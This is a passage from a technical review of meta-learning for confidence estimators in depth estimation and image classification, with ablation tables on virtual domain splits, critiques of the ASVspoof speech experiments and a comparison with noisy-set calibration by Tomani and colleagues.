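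In the example with 50,000 images, the clusters would average around 4,200 images each, although K-means doesn't guarantee equal sizes. The program repeats the clustering every epoch, using the estimator's current features. This is useful because the clusters differ in properties those features already capture, which are the ones the estimator could wrongly rely on. However, the clustering can't separate images by a property the features don't yet capture.

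The supplement shows sample pictures from the clusters of four datasets, and Qu and colleagues describe the clusters as having distinct styles. The pictures are fair evidence that the clusters look different, but much weaker evidence that an estimator trained on one cluster would fail on another, which a useful virtual test requires. The clusters may also differ in their share of errors, for example if one collects the darkest pictures, so an even-numbered episode can accidentally change both the inputs and the labels.

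### How much do the settings matter?

Qu and colleagues tried other numbers of clusters and other ways of dividing the data for the odd-numbered episodes. They tested estimators fine-tuned on Cityscapes, using ordinary Cityscapes photographs and versions with the heaviest simulated fog and rain. The table gives AUSE based on relative error, where lower is better. The starting point is Yu and colleagues' estimator, trained without episodes.

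| Setting | Cityscapes | Heaviest fog | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No episodes | 6.55 | 5.05 | 5.80 |
| 2 clusters, 60/40 split | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.86 |
| 4 clusters, 60/40 split | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 6 clusters, 60/40 split | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 8 clusters, 60/40 split | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 6 clusters, 50/50 split | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 6 clusters, 70/30 split | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

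Two clusters are clearly too few, and using more than six brings no improvement. One likely reason two are too few is that they provide little variety, with only two ways to pair a virtual training cluster with a virtual testing cluster, compared with 30 for six clusters. Two clusters are also broad mixtures, so the contrast between them may be weaker.

The proportions of the split matter less. In the 50,000-image example, changing the split from 60/40 to even would raise the number of errors available for virtual testing from 100 to 125, and changing it to 70/30 would lower the number to 75. If having too few errors were the main limit on the method, the even split should have done best, but it did slightly worse than 60/40 on all three test sets. These differences are small enough that another random seed might change the ranking, so they don't show whether repeated errors do harm.

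The settings that Qu and colleagues use elsewhere are also the best or joint best in nearly every column. That would be less impressive if they chose the settings using these same test sets, but the improvement over the estimator without episodes is so large that this hardly matters here. Making the virtual sets differ deliberately matters far more than exactly how they differ, since virtual sets drawn at random gave almost none of the improvement.

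### Domains that come with the data

Many datasets already have labelled groups, so nobody has to infer them. Li and colleagues held out one artistic style in each episode, and a similar scheme for text could hold out everything written by one language model. Qin and colleagues had 22 domains for their speech detectors: six voice-faking techniques from the ASVspoof 2019 collection, eight from ASVspoof 5 and eight from CFAD, a Chinese collection of fake audio. When they trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, they had only six domains, so they added artificial noise to the recordings and treated the noisy copies as six more.

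Ready-made labels let a person say what the detector was trained on, but they may not mark the differences that affect detection. Two voice-faking programs with different names can leave nearly the same traces in a recording, and a single label such as "photograph" can cover both close-ups and landscapes.

Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Domain Discovery from Multiple Sources to Improve Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested whether replacing the given domain labels helps. They started from GroupDRO, a training method without episodes that puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss. With the given domains as groups, GroupDRO did worse than pooled training on all four image benchmarks they tabulated. They then ignored the given domains and formed four groups by applying K-means to the classifier's features, repeating the clustering every 300 training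 steps. Average accuracy on unseen domains rose on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points. The largest gain, from 43.2% to 47.5%, was on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites.

This is the closest evidence that clusters can work better than given domains, and it supports Qu and colleagues' choice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, because the new version also added a loss term that balances group weights against the losses of individual images. The task was also classification rather than confidence estimation.

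Thopalli and colleagues also built a method with episodes, called DREAME, which never assigns a fixed domain to an image. It trains three networks side by side. Each takes an inner step on a batch pooled from all the source domains. The program then takes a separate batch from each domain and has to decide which network to test on it. For each network it computes the dot product between the gradient on the pooled batch and the gradient on the new batch:

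score = ∇L_pooled · ∇L_new

The network with the highest score gets the new batch as its virtual testing set. A network that gets no such batch continues with ordinary training. At the end, the three networks' predictions are averaged.

DREAME thus matches each network with the data on which its trial step is most likely to help, which is nearly the opposite of looking for the sharpest contrast. Qin and colleagues accept strong disagreement between gradients and then remove part of it, while Thopalli and colleagues avoid much of it by sending the batch to another network. In their test on one benchmark, assigning batches by gradient agreement worked better than assigning them by lowest loss.

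DREAME had the best average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, reaching 87.4% on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 86.7% for the clustered version of GroupDRO. But DREAME averages three networks, which often improves accuracy by itself, so the gain can't all be credited to the learned groups. In the example images, the networks specialised partly by visual style and partly by content, and one received many of the pictures of people.

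### Making up new domains

If all the training data look alike, clustering has little to find. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, generate the missing variety. They start with ordinary images and alter the pixels so that the classifier finds them harder. The program computes the gradient with respect to the image instead of the network's parameters, and moves the image a few steps uphill on

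classification loss − a × feature distance + b × reconstruction error

The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. The feature distance measures how far the altered image's features in the classifier are from the original's. Subtracting it keeps the image's content close to the original, so a picture of a 7 should still count as a 7. The reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Because this autoencoder has trained only on the available domain, it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Adding its error pushes the altered images away from that domain.

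In each round the program generates another domain this way. The original images form the virtual training set, and all the domains generated so far form the virtual testing set. The update rule is otherwise the same as the one Qu and colleagues use.

Qiao and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit collections, including house numbers. The average accuracy shows which parts of the method mattered:

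| Training method | Average accuracy on unseen digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.3% |
| Generated domains, without the push away from the original | 55.4% |
| Generated domains, without episodes | 58.6% |
| Full method | 59.5% |

Most of the gain came from having the generated images at all. The push away from the original domain added 4.1 points, and the episodes added 0.9. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe artificial damage, such as blur and noise, the push added 3.7 points and the episodes added 1.4. So for this method, how the virtual testing set differs seems to matter more than how the episode uses it.

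More difference helps only up to a point. Accuracy peaked with three generated domains and fell steadily as their number rose to ten. It also peaked at a moderate value of b and dropped slightly beyond it. Qiao and colleagues explain that a large b creates images too far from anything real. They chose both settings by the best accuracy, and the accuracies in their tuning curves match the level they report for the unseen digits. They therefore seem to have tuned the method on the test collections, which would slightly inflate the full method's reported accuracy.

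Altering images could also help train a confidence estimator, though these experiments didn't train one. The program could run the frozen task model on each altered image and compare the prediction with the original right answer. Because the alterations make images harder, many predictions would be wrong, so the estimator would get many new errors to learn from instead of the same 100. But these errors would be artificial, and the estimator could learn to spot traces of the alteration, which would be no use on a real foggy street.

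### Similar and distant splits in the speech study

Qin and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a split simulates a real shift. They took 14 voice-faking techniques, six from ASVspoof 2019 and eight from ASVspoof 5, then trained a detector on each technique separately and tested it on all the others. When both techniques came from ASVspoof 5, accuracy often stayed fairly high. When they came from different collections, it fell as low as 40.4%. A new technique is therefore not always a new domain for the detector.

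Qin and colleagues then trained two detectors with episodes, both using techniques 7 to 9 for virtual training. For virtual testing, one used the similar techniques 10 to 12 and the other used the distant techniques 4 to 6. On the development set of ASVspoof 2019, which they call entirely unseen, the detector with similar splits reached 67.08% accuracy and the one with distant splits reached 95.04%. They conclude that simulated shifts are critical for meta-learning.

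The gap is huge, but it has a simpler explanation. According to the challenge paper *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the development set contains fakes made with the same algorithms as the training set. Techniques 4 to 6 come from that training set and appeared in the virtual testing batches of the detector with distant splits, so it had already learned from half of the six techniques in the test. The training and development sets have different speakers but identical recording conditions for the source speech. The other detector had no examples from ASVspoof 2019 in either virtual set.

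So the comparison mixes the effect of how different the virtual sets were from each other with the effect of how close the training data came to the test. Plain pooled training on techniques 4 to 9 would have helped to separate the two. If it also reached about 95%, there would be no reason to attribute the result to the episodes. The same collection also contained a better test set, since a later account of the challenge, *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), lists 11 further techniques that appear only in the evaluation data. Even these would somewhat favour the detector with distant splits, because the source recordings have so much in common. A collection unrelated to either virtual set would be better still.

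Accuracy is also a poor measure here. *Audio Spoofing Verification using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks by Transfer Learning* (2020) lists 2,548 genuine recordings and 22,296 fakes in the development set, so a detector that called everything fake would be right 89.7% of the time. If Qin and colleagues computed plain accuracy on the full set, the detector with distant splits scored only about five points higher than that, and its roughly 1,230 mistakes could include almost half of the genuine recordings. The detector with similar splits scored much lower than 89.7% and must have labeled at least a quarter of the fakes as genuine. Part of its failure might come from a badly placed threshold, which would not have affected an equal error rate.

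The test of single techniques against each other is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this comparison, and it gives a good reason to distrust splits based only on names. Qin and colleagues respond by placing several domains on each side of every split, so that the two sides are likely to have at least some real difference.

If an episode draws one of the 14 techniques at random for each side, both come from the same collection 47% of the time. If it draws three for each side, all six come from the same collection only 1% of the time. But the probability of a clean contrast, with one collection on the virtual training side and the other on the virtual testing side, also falls, from 53% to under 4%. Most episodes then have both collections on at least one side, so the difference between the virtual sets is more reliable but weaker. Someone who already knows which domains are far apart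 could choose the splits deliberately instead of drawing them at random.

### Checking a split before training

The same kind of cross-test works for a confidence estimator. With six clusters, a practitioner can train a small estimator on each one and test it on held-out pictures from all six. That takes six short training runs and gives 36 results, 30 of them from testing an estimator on a cluster it wasn't trained on. AUROC is a better measure here than accuracy because the share of correct predictions may vary from cluster to cluster.

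Suppose that the estimator trained on cluster A has an AUROC of 0.88 on new pictures from A, 0.87 on cluster B and 0.70 on cluster C. Using A and B as the two virtual sets would probably teach it little. C looks more promising, but its pictures might just be hard to judge. If an estimator trained on C also gets only 0.70 on new pictures from C, the pictures themselves are hard. If it gets 0.88, A and C are a useful pair, because A either lacks something that the estimator could learn from C or contains a cue that fails on C.

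The shortage of errors also limits the check. A cluster of 4,200 images with 1% errors has 42 errors, and holding out a fifth of the cluster leaves about eight for testing. An AUROC based on eight errors can vary a lot by chance. Testing on each fifth in turn uses all 42, but even then only large drops in AUROC are meaningful.

Tracing where the final test data came from before training starts is also worthwhile. The speech pilot went wrong here because the detector's virtual testing data and the supposedly unseen recordings shared algorithms. For driving photographs, the equivalent mistake would be to hold out a city for the final test while keeping pictures from that city, or from the same drive, in one of the clusters.

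The cross-test doesn't show how large a drop is best. The results of Qiao and colleagues suggest that a virtual testing set can be too far away to help, and how far is too far probably depends on the task. A practitioner can try a nearer and a farther split and compare them on validation data from a source that neither split uses. Because Qu and colleagues form new clusters every epoch, a check before training covers only the first set. Repeating it once or twice during training would show whether the clusters still differ in a way that affects the estimator.

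## How much did the method improve the original detectors, and why?

Qu and colleagues published their experiments in 2022, using vision models of that time. They kept the task models frozen and used confidence estimators designed by other researchers, so only the training procedure changed. For depth, they used SLURP, the estimator by Yu and colleagues. They report one figure for each result, with no repeated runs or error bars, which matters most where the differences are small.

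### Depth estimation

The table shows AUROC for SLURP trained in its original way and with episodes. Two partial versions each use only one of the constructions, varying either the share of correct predictions or the inputs. For the first two rows, the estimator was trained only on KITTI. For the others, Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned it on clear Cityscapes photographs.

| Test photographs | SLURP | Only shares varied | Only inputs varied | Both varied |
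|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.895 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| Cityscapes, before fine-tuning | 0.400 | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.601 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 0.849 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.933 |
| Lightest fog | 0.788 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Heaviest fog | 0.801 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.938 |
| Lightest rain | 0.847 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.923 |
| Heaviest rain | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.909 |

The full method gained only 0.003 on KITTI itself. This is a little surprising, because the imbalance in KITTI's training labels (99.8% to 0.2%) is one of the two problems the method is supposed to fix. But four other methods also scored between 0.882 and 0.897 there. They include an ensemble, which trains three depth models and measures how much they disagree, and ConfidNet, a separate estimator first designed for classifiers. These methods are very different but have similar scores, so the remaining mistakes may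 just be hard to predict from a photograph and a depth map.

The largest gain was on Cityscapes before fine-tuning, where the full method raised SLURP's score by 0.201, from 0.400 to 0.601. About half of that gain only brought the estimator up to chance level (0.5). At 0.601, a wrong pixel still gets a higher confidence than a right one in about 40% of pairs, so the scores are too unreliable to use in a car. SLURP was also a weak starting point here. ConfidNet, the best earlier method, reached 0.519 without episodes, and the full method improved on that by 0.082. On AUSE-Absrel, which takes the size of the errors into account, the full method reduced SLURP's 10.90 to 5.32, but ConfidNet already scored 5.75.

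After fine-tuning, the estimator gained 0.084 on clear photographs, although the training and test pictures now came from the same collection. AUSE-Absrel improved even more, falling from 6.55 to 0.62. That is remarkably close to a perfect 0, since some depth errors are presumably due to chance. In fog and rain, the full method scored between 0.58 and 0.80, while every method without episodes in the same comparison stayed above 3.7. This result most needs confirmation from another laboratory.

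### The gains don't grow with the shift

The gain shrank as the weather got worse, from 0.146 in the lightest fog to 0.137 in the heaviest, and from 0.076 to 0.052 in rain. The gain on clear photographs lies between the gains in rain and fog. This suggests that episodes did not mainly teach the estimator to handle unfamiliar inputs, because the gain would then be smallest on clear photographs and grow as the weather got worse.

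The severity levels may be a poor measure of difficulty, though, because SLURP's own AUROC rose slightly as the fog or rain got heavier. Bad weather changes the depth model's errors as well as how the images look, and large errors may be easier to detect than subtle ones. The weather is also simulated on Cityscapes images, so these tests don't combine bad weather with a new city or camera.

It is also unclear which scores are for fog and which are for rain. Qu and colleagues took the original SLURP's scores from Yu and colleagues, but the table lists under fog the scores that Yu and colleagues list under rain, and vice versa. One of the two papers must have swapped the labels. The comparisons before and after training with episodes are probably still sound, because slight changes to SLURP gave nearly the same score in the same column. With randomly drawn virtual sets, for example, AUROC was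 0.803 where the original had 0.801, and 0.859 where it had 0.857. Such close matches would be unlikely if Qu and colleagues had paired scores from different weather.

### Do the two constructions do different jobs?

The partial versions of the method help explain the improvement. On Cityscapes before fine-tuning, varying the shares gained 0.109 and varying the inputs gained 0.124. Doing both gained 0.201, not far below the sum of 0.233. In the heaviest fog, the separate gains were 0.063 and 0.080, and the combined gain was 0.137, close to the sum of 0.143. The overlap was proportionally larger on clear photographs, where gains of 0.059 and 0.051 sum to 0.110 but the combined gain was 0.084.

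The results suggest that the estimator learns partly different things from the two constructions. If both helped only by making training more varied generally, the second should have added less once the first was in place. But each also helped with the problem it wasn't designed for. Varying only the shares improved the ranking in fog, although those episodes never deliberately paired different kinds of picture. Errors probably occur more often in some kinds of picture than in others, so a batch with many errors will also look different.

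### Simpler remedies on the same network

An estimator with too few errors to learn from has simpler options than meta-learning. Qu and colleagues added five of them to SLURP:

- Reweighting multiplies the loss on wrong predictions by a larger number.
- Resampling shows the estimator wrong predictions more often.
- Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, 40% of them in this case.
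- Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the estimator already handles well.
- Mixup adds blends of two training inputs.

Each of these helped a little. On clear Cityscapes photographs, resampling and mixup together did best among them, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.933 for the full method. On Cityscapes before fine-tuning, the two together reached 0.431, compared with 0.601 for the full method.

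A poorly chosen weight could have limited reweighting's performance, so Qu and colleagues also tried counting each error 5, 10, 20 or 40 times as much as a correct prediction. The best weight, 20, gave 0.860 on clear photographs. The partial version that varies only the shares reached 0.908, so a better weight is unlikely to close the gap. None of these remedies uses additional held-out errors.

### Image classification

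For MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, Qu and colleagues added episodes to ConfidNet, which is trained to predict the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. This probability is usually low when the classifier is wrong. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, they used an estimator with Steep Slope Loss, which pushes apart the features of right and wrong predictions. The table gives AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% true positives, both in percent.

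| Dataset | AUROC, original | AUROC, with episodes | False positives, original | False positives, with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82 | 98.91 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.12 | 92.26 | 44.94 | 44.69 |
| ImageNet | 73.68 | 78.60 | 80.48 | 76.70 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 gains depend on very few predictions. For every method that leaves the MNIST classifier unchanged, the false positive rate is a multiple of 1/90, so the classifier apparently made 90 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. The original estimator missed three of them and the new one missed two. The CIFAR-10 rates fit a classifier with 781 mistakes, of which the original estimator missed 351 and the new one 349. An estimator with Steep Slope Loss and no episodes missed the same number as the new one on both datasets.

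AUROC is less coarse because it uses the whole ranking, but with 781 mistakes its sampling error is around half a percentage point, several times the gain of 0.14. Two estimators tested on the same photographs share much of that error, so a small difference between them is more credible. Without repeated runs, though, it's impossible to tell whether another random seed would give the same result.

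The improvement on ImageNet is clearer, at almost five points, but AUPR-Error rose only from 10.26 to 10.33. That measure depends heavily on the predictions with the lowest confidence scores, so the new estimator seems to rank predictions better in general without being much better at picking out the most suspicious ones. The ImageNet comparison includes only the original estimator and the full method, so it can't show whether resampling or joint training would have done just as well.

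All of these classifiers were tested on new pictures from the same dataset they were trained on. Qu and colleagues correctly point out that some shift exists even within one dataset, but it is far smaller than the shift from KITTI to Cityscapes. The classification results therefore provide little evidence about how the method performs on unfamiliar inputs.

The MNIST results also offer some evidence on whether it hurts that the estimator sees the same few errors repeatedly. Plain resampling, which also repeats them, lowered AUPR-Error from 45.89 to 33.57, and reweighting lowered it to 31.67, while episodes that varied only the share of errors raised it from 45.89 to 46.71. Repeating scarce errors can therefore hurt performance, but the episodes avoided this for reasons that remain unclear.

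### Which part of the method matters?

The full method adds two things to ordinary training: the inner step and the deliberate difference between the virtual sets. Qu and colleagues tested each without the other, again with the estimator fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The table gives AUROC on clear photographs.

| | No deliberate difference between sets | Sets made to differ |
|---|---|---|
| No inner step | 0.849 | 0.867 |
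| Inner step | 0.852 | 0.933 |

The top left cell is the original SLURP, which has no virtual sets. Drawing two sets at random and adding their losses would be nearly equivalent to the original.

The inner step alone added 0.003, and using different sets alone added 0.018. Together, these separate gains would bring the score to 0.870, but the full method reached 0.933, so about three quarters of the total gain appears only when both changes are present. The proportion is similar in the heaviest fog and rain.

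It makes sense that neither change did much alone. Without an inner step, the odd-numbered episodes mostly just show the estimator more errors, which is also what resampling does. The scores bear this out:

| Training | Clear | Heaviest fog | Heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.866 |
| Joint training on different sets | 0.867 | 0.829 | 0.869 |
| Full method | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

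With random sets, a step that helps one batch will usually help the other, so testing it on the second batch adds little.

This comparison is the best evidence for the method, but it covers only the estimator after fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues do not report these controls for the harder move from KITTI to Cityscapes without fine-tuning. Plain resampling reached only 0.404 there, so joint training might well have stayed near 0.40 too, though this is a guess.

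The gap between 0.867 and 0.933 is probably not due to luck. The tests of other settings work as rough substitutes for repeated runs. AUROC on clear photographs was 0.933 with either six or eight clusters, and 0.925 and 0.929 with other ways of dividing the data. Even with two clusters, the worst setting tested, it was 0.911. These runs may have shared a random seed or a starting network, so they could understate the variation, but the variation would have to be much larger than it looks to produce a gap of 0.066.

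A difference in how the program trains the network is harder to rule out. SLURP is sensitive to such choices. When Yu and colleagues replaced its cross-entropy loss with a squared-error loss, AUROC on clear photographs dropped from 0.849 to 0.766, a change about as large as the gain from Qu and colleagues' whole method. Qu and colleagues' code is unlikely to just contain a better general training recipe, because the control with random sets scored 0.852, close to SLURP's published 0.849. The cause of the large gain must take effect only when the sets differ and the inner step is present.

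### Is gradient alignment strong enough?

Qu and colleagues attribute the gain to knowledge that holds across both sets. Their mathematical argument uses the first-order expansion, where the only difference from joint training is the alignment term:

−α∇L_tr(φ)·∇L_te(φ)

With α = 0.0005, the value used for depth estimation, and gradients of length 1, the term is +0.0005 when the gradients conflict completely and −0.0005 when they agree completely, a difference of 0.001 in the objective. For comparison, an estimator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each set. It's hard to see how a difference of 0.001 could cut AUSE-Absrel from 5.11, the score of joint training, to 0.62.

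However, the term grows with the product of the two gradients' lengths. If both lengths are 10, the difference between conflict and agreement is 0.1, which is no longer negligible. Such lengths are quite possible in a large network. SLURP adds about 40 million parameters to the depth model, based on the parameter counts that Yu and colleagues report. A gradient with that many entries has length 10 if their typical size is only 0.0016. Qu and colleagues don't report the lengths of their gradients, so the size of the term is unknown.

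The length of the inner step could also depend heavily on whether the program sums the loss over pixels or averages it. Yu and colleagues write their loss as a sum, whereas common software averages by default. The formulas of Qu and colleagues would fit either. If a batch has 100,000 pixels with a known depth, the gradient of the sum is 100,000 times as long as the gradient of the average, so an inner step on the sum with α = 0.0005 is the same as one on the average with α = 50. A step that long would probably have wrecked training even with random sets, but the control with random sets trained normally. The program might still sum over fewer pixels, or average over only part of the batch, and the inner step could then be much longer than one would expect from α without wrecking training.

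If alignment produced the gain, gains should generally be larger where α is larger, and the results show some sign of this. On CIFAR-10, where Qu and colleagues set α to 0.00001, the full method removed about 2% of the gap between the original AUROC and a perfect score. It removed about 8% on MNIST, where α was 0.0001, and about 56% on clear Cityscapes photographs, where α was 0.0005 for depth estimation. However, it removed only about 3% on KITTI, which used the same α as Cityscapes. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

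### What else could produce the gap?

One possible explanation is a side effect of batch normalisation. DenseNet, the image network in SLURP, uses this operation during training to rescale the values in each channel by their mean and spread over the current batch. Suppose the full method runs the two virtual sets through the network separately, but joint training combines them into one batch. If one set is dark and the other bright, joint training would rescale both by statistics that suit neither, while the full method would rescale each set by its own. With random sets, the statistics would be nearly the same either way.

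That would produce the pattern in the two-by-two table even if gradient alignment had no effect. There is no direct evidence that it happened. Qu and colleagues give the objective for joint training but don't explain how they formed its batches, and they could just as naturally have used two separate passes. Running joint training both ways would be an easy way to check.

Unequal tuning might also explain part of the full method's advantage over joint training. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than a control, and a learning rate that suits the full method may not suit joint training. The full method clearly beat joint training with every number of clusters and every split that Qu and colleagues tried, but those runs didn't vary the learning rate of joint training, so a better-tuned control might narrow the gap.

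A third explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the final parameters. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters move slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. Many researchers expect flat minima to work better on new data, because a change in the data shifts the loss surface somewhat, and the loss rises less at a flat minimum when that happens. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also uses a trial step, in its case to search for flat minima. It moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters.

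The inner step can act like SAM's trial step when the virtual sets conflict. A step that lowers the virtual training loss then raises the virtual testing loss, so the program lowers the testing loss from a point worse than the current one. With random sets the step usually lowers both losses, so this effect should mostly disappear, as it did in the control. The length of the step is again a difficulty, because SAM commonly uses a trial step of about 0.05, and with α = 0.0005 the inner step is that long only if the gradient has length 100.

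The most informative experiment would be to vary α while keeping everything else fixed, including how the program forms batches. As α approaches 0, the full method turns into joint training, so AUROC on clear photographs should fall from 0.933 towards 0.867. If it stayed near 0.93 with a tiny α, the gain would have to come from some other difference in the program. Recording the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them would then show whether alignment is large enough to matter. One could test the flatness explanation by adding SAM to joint training and checking whether AUROC reaches 0.93 without an inner step.

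### The journal version and later work

A year later, *Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Foo and colleagues, 2023) kept the virtual training and testing sets but changed the update rule so that the estimator converges to "flat meta minima", presumably flat minima of the objective for the whole episode. The paper also added experiments on semantic segmentation, where a task model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Segmentation is a useful addition because, like depth estimation, it needs a confidence score for each pixel, but its predictions are either right or wrong and need no 25% cut-off.

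The abstract of *Towards More Reliable Confidence Estimation* reports improvements on depth, classification and segmentation but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new rule and how much was already there in 2022. Only the original results include the two-by-two comparison, which used the plain rule.

There were independent reasons to try flat minima in meta-learning. *Sharp-MAML* (2022) combined SAM with MAML because an objective that contains a trial step may have more local minima and saddle points (places where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions) than ordinary training. The combination outperformed plain MAML in its experiments. In domain generalisation, *Meta Curvature-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2024) minimises the ordinary training loss together with two measures of curvature, one from SAM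 and one from meta-learning. The curvature measure is designed to have little influence early in training and more as the model approaches a minimum. Both papers make the change to the update rule plausible, but neither tests it for training a confidence estimator.

Yu, Franchi and colleagues, who designed SLURP, were well placed to repeat the depth experiments, but their next work took a different approach. *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression* (2023) mentions the method of Qu and colleagues only briefly, as an attempt to make estimators like SLURP generalise better. Yu and colleagues deal with the scarcity of errors by changing the labels. They sort the pixels in each photograph by the size of the depth error, divide them into groups of equal size, and train a network to predict each pixel's group. This keeps the labels balanced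 even if the depth model almost never fails, and no pixel has to appear more often than another.

A drawback of this labelling is that the largest errors in an excellent depth map get the same label as the largest errors in a terrible one. The labels rank pixels within a photograph but no longer show whether a prediction is acceptable. Partly for this reason, the 2023 design keeps a second network that estimates the actual size of the errors. The design uses the network trained on groups to flag unfamiliar inputs, because its designers see no sound basis for inferring unfamiliarity from a predicted error.

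There is no known independent replication of Qu and colleagues' results, though one may exist. The best result to replicate first would be the drop in AUSE-Absrel from 6.55 to 0.62 on clear Cityscapes photographs, because an effect that large should be easy to see even in a few repeated runs.

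## Does it beat fine-tuning on held-out samples or plain pooled training?

Fine-tuning is probably worthwhile when labelled images from the new setting are available. Qu and colleagues got their best depth results by fine-tuning with episodes. On clear Cityscapes photographs, ordinary fine-tuning did much better than training with episodes on KITTI alone, although part of the gap came from the improved depth model.

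The comparison is less clear when the only spare data are held-out samples from the original dataset. Qu and colleagues name one such method as a rival. *Supplementary Material for Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) describes how to adjust a classifier's confidence using noisy copies of a held-out set.

### Calibrating on noisy pictures

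A calibrator is a small function that adjusts a classifier's confidence to better match how often the classifier is correct. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest, divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 4, the favoured class gets a probability of 0.98. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.88.

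Researchers usually fit this number on a clean validation set, where the classifier is mostly right. The result suits clean pictures but can leave the classifier far too confident on unusual ones. Tomani and colleagues therefore make the validation set harder in controlled steps. If *C* is the number of classes, *a* the accuracy on clean pictures and *N* the number of steps, the target accuracies are

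Aᵢ = 1/C + (i − 1)(a − 1/C)/(N − 1), for i = 1, …, N

For a ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy and five steps, the targets are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. For each target, the program searches for the amount of random noise that, added to every pixel, brings the classifier's accuracy to that level. It then pools all the noisy copies and fits the calibrator on them, leaving the classifier unchanged.

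Adding noise to a picture doesn't change its correct class, so the procedure creates new errors without any new labelling. In this example, the 1,000 validation pictures contain 100 errors, while the five sets of copies contain 2,500 errors in total.

Tomani and colleagues measure success by the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are grouped by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a classifier is about 90% confident in 100 predictions and gets 70 right, that group has a gap of 0.2. If it is about 60% confident in another 100 and gets 60 right, the second gap is 0 and the ECE is 0.1.

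The table gives the average ECE of four CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures that Tomani and colleagues rotated, sheared, shifted or zoomed by increasing amounts. Basic Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its group, so it has more numbers to fit.

| Network | No calibrator | Platt, clean set | Platt, noisy set | Histogram, clean set | Histogram, noisy set |
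|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.254 | 0.086 |
| ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.211 | 0.181 | 0.220 | 0.101 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 0.109 | 0.205 | 0.096 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.159 | 0.180 | 0.182 | 0.191 | 0.099 |

Fitting histogram binning on the noisy set instead of the clean one cut its error by about half on three networks and by two thirds on VGG19. Fitting it on the clean set was sometimes worse than not using it at all.

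Tomani and colleagues also tested the five main calibrators on four CIFAR-10 and seven ImageNet classifiers. The noisy set lowered the ECE in 51 of the 55 combinations. The worst exception was temperature scaling on an ImageNet VGG19, where the noisy set roughly doubled the ECE.

### Does the extra set cause overfitting?

Qu and colleagues object that methods like this are "prone to overfit these rare samples or the additional set of samples". None of the tables in their 2022 paper includes the method of Tomani and colleagues, so they have no measurement to support the objection. The abstract of the 2023 journal version gives no figures for this or any other comparison.

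The overfitting objection is weak against temperature scaling, because it's hard to overfit thousands of pictures with one parameter. The depth estimator that Qu and colleagues train has about 40 million parameters, and their own procedure also trains the estimator on the same few errors repeatedly.

The test pictures provide more direct evidence. Tomani and colleagues fitted their calibrators on pictures with pixel noise and tested them on rotated, sheared, shifted and zoomed pictures. A calibrator that had learned something specific to noise should have done badly on these, but most did much better than calibrators fitted on clean pictures.

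Overfitting is also a poor explanation for the failures. Isotonic regression, one of the most flexible of the main calibrators, fits a non-decreasing step function with as many steps as needed to fit the data. The noisy set lowered its ECE on all 11 networks, by 22% to 76%. Temperature scaling, which is the least able to overfit, got worse on two of them. A better explanation for its failures is that a single temperature can't suit every level of noise.

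When Tomani and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on the clean set, it raised the average cross-entropy of an ImageNet ResNet50 from 2.81 to 7.97, which suggests that it gave some true classes almost no probability. Fitting it on the noisy set gave 2.93, so the additional samples removed most of the increase, but the original model was still slightly better by this measure.

Qu and colleagues are right about small sets. When Tomani and colleagues reduced the size of the validation set, isotonic regression had a higher calibration error. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy, because it can change which class gets the highest score. Judging by the range they plot, accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most. Both problems shrank as the set grew towards 5,000 images.

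The type of noise matters too. Tomani and colleagues repeated the procedure for the CIFAR-10 VGG19 with four changes more natural than pixel noise, including blur and altered colour saturation. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.102 with these changes, compared with 0.158 with the clean set and roughly 0.05 with pixel noise. It's a little surprising that the less realistic pictures worked better. Tomani and colleagues conclude that their noisy set represents shifts in general, but the even spacing of the accuracy levels may have mattered more than how the pictures looked.

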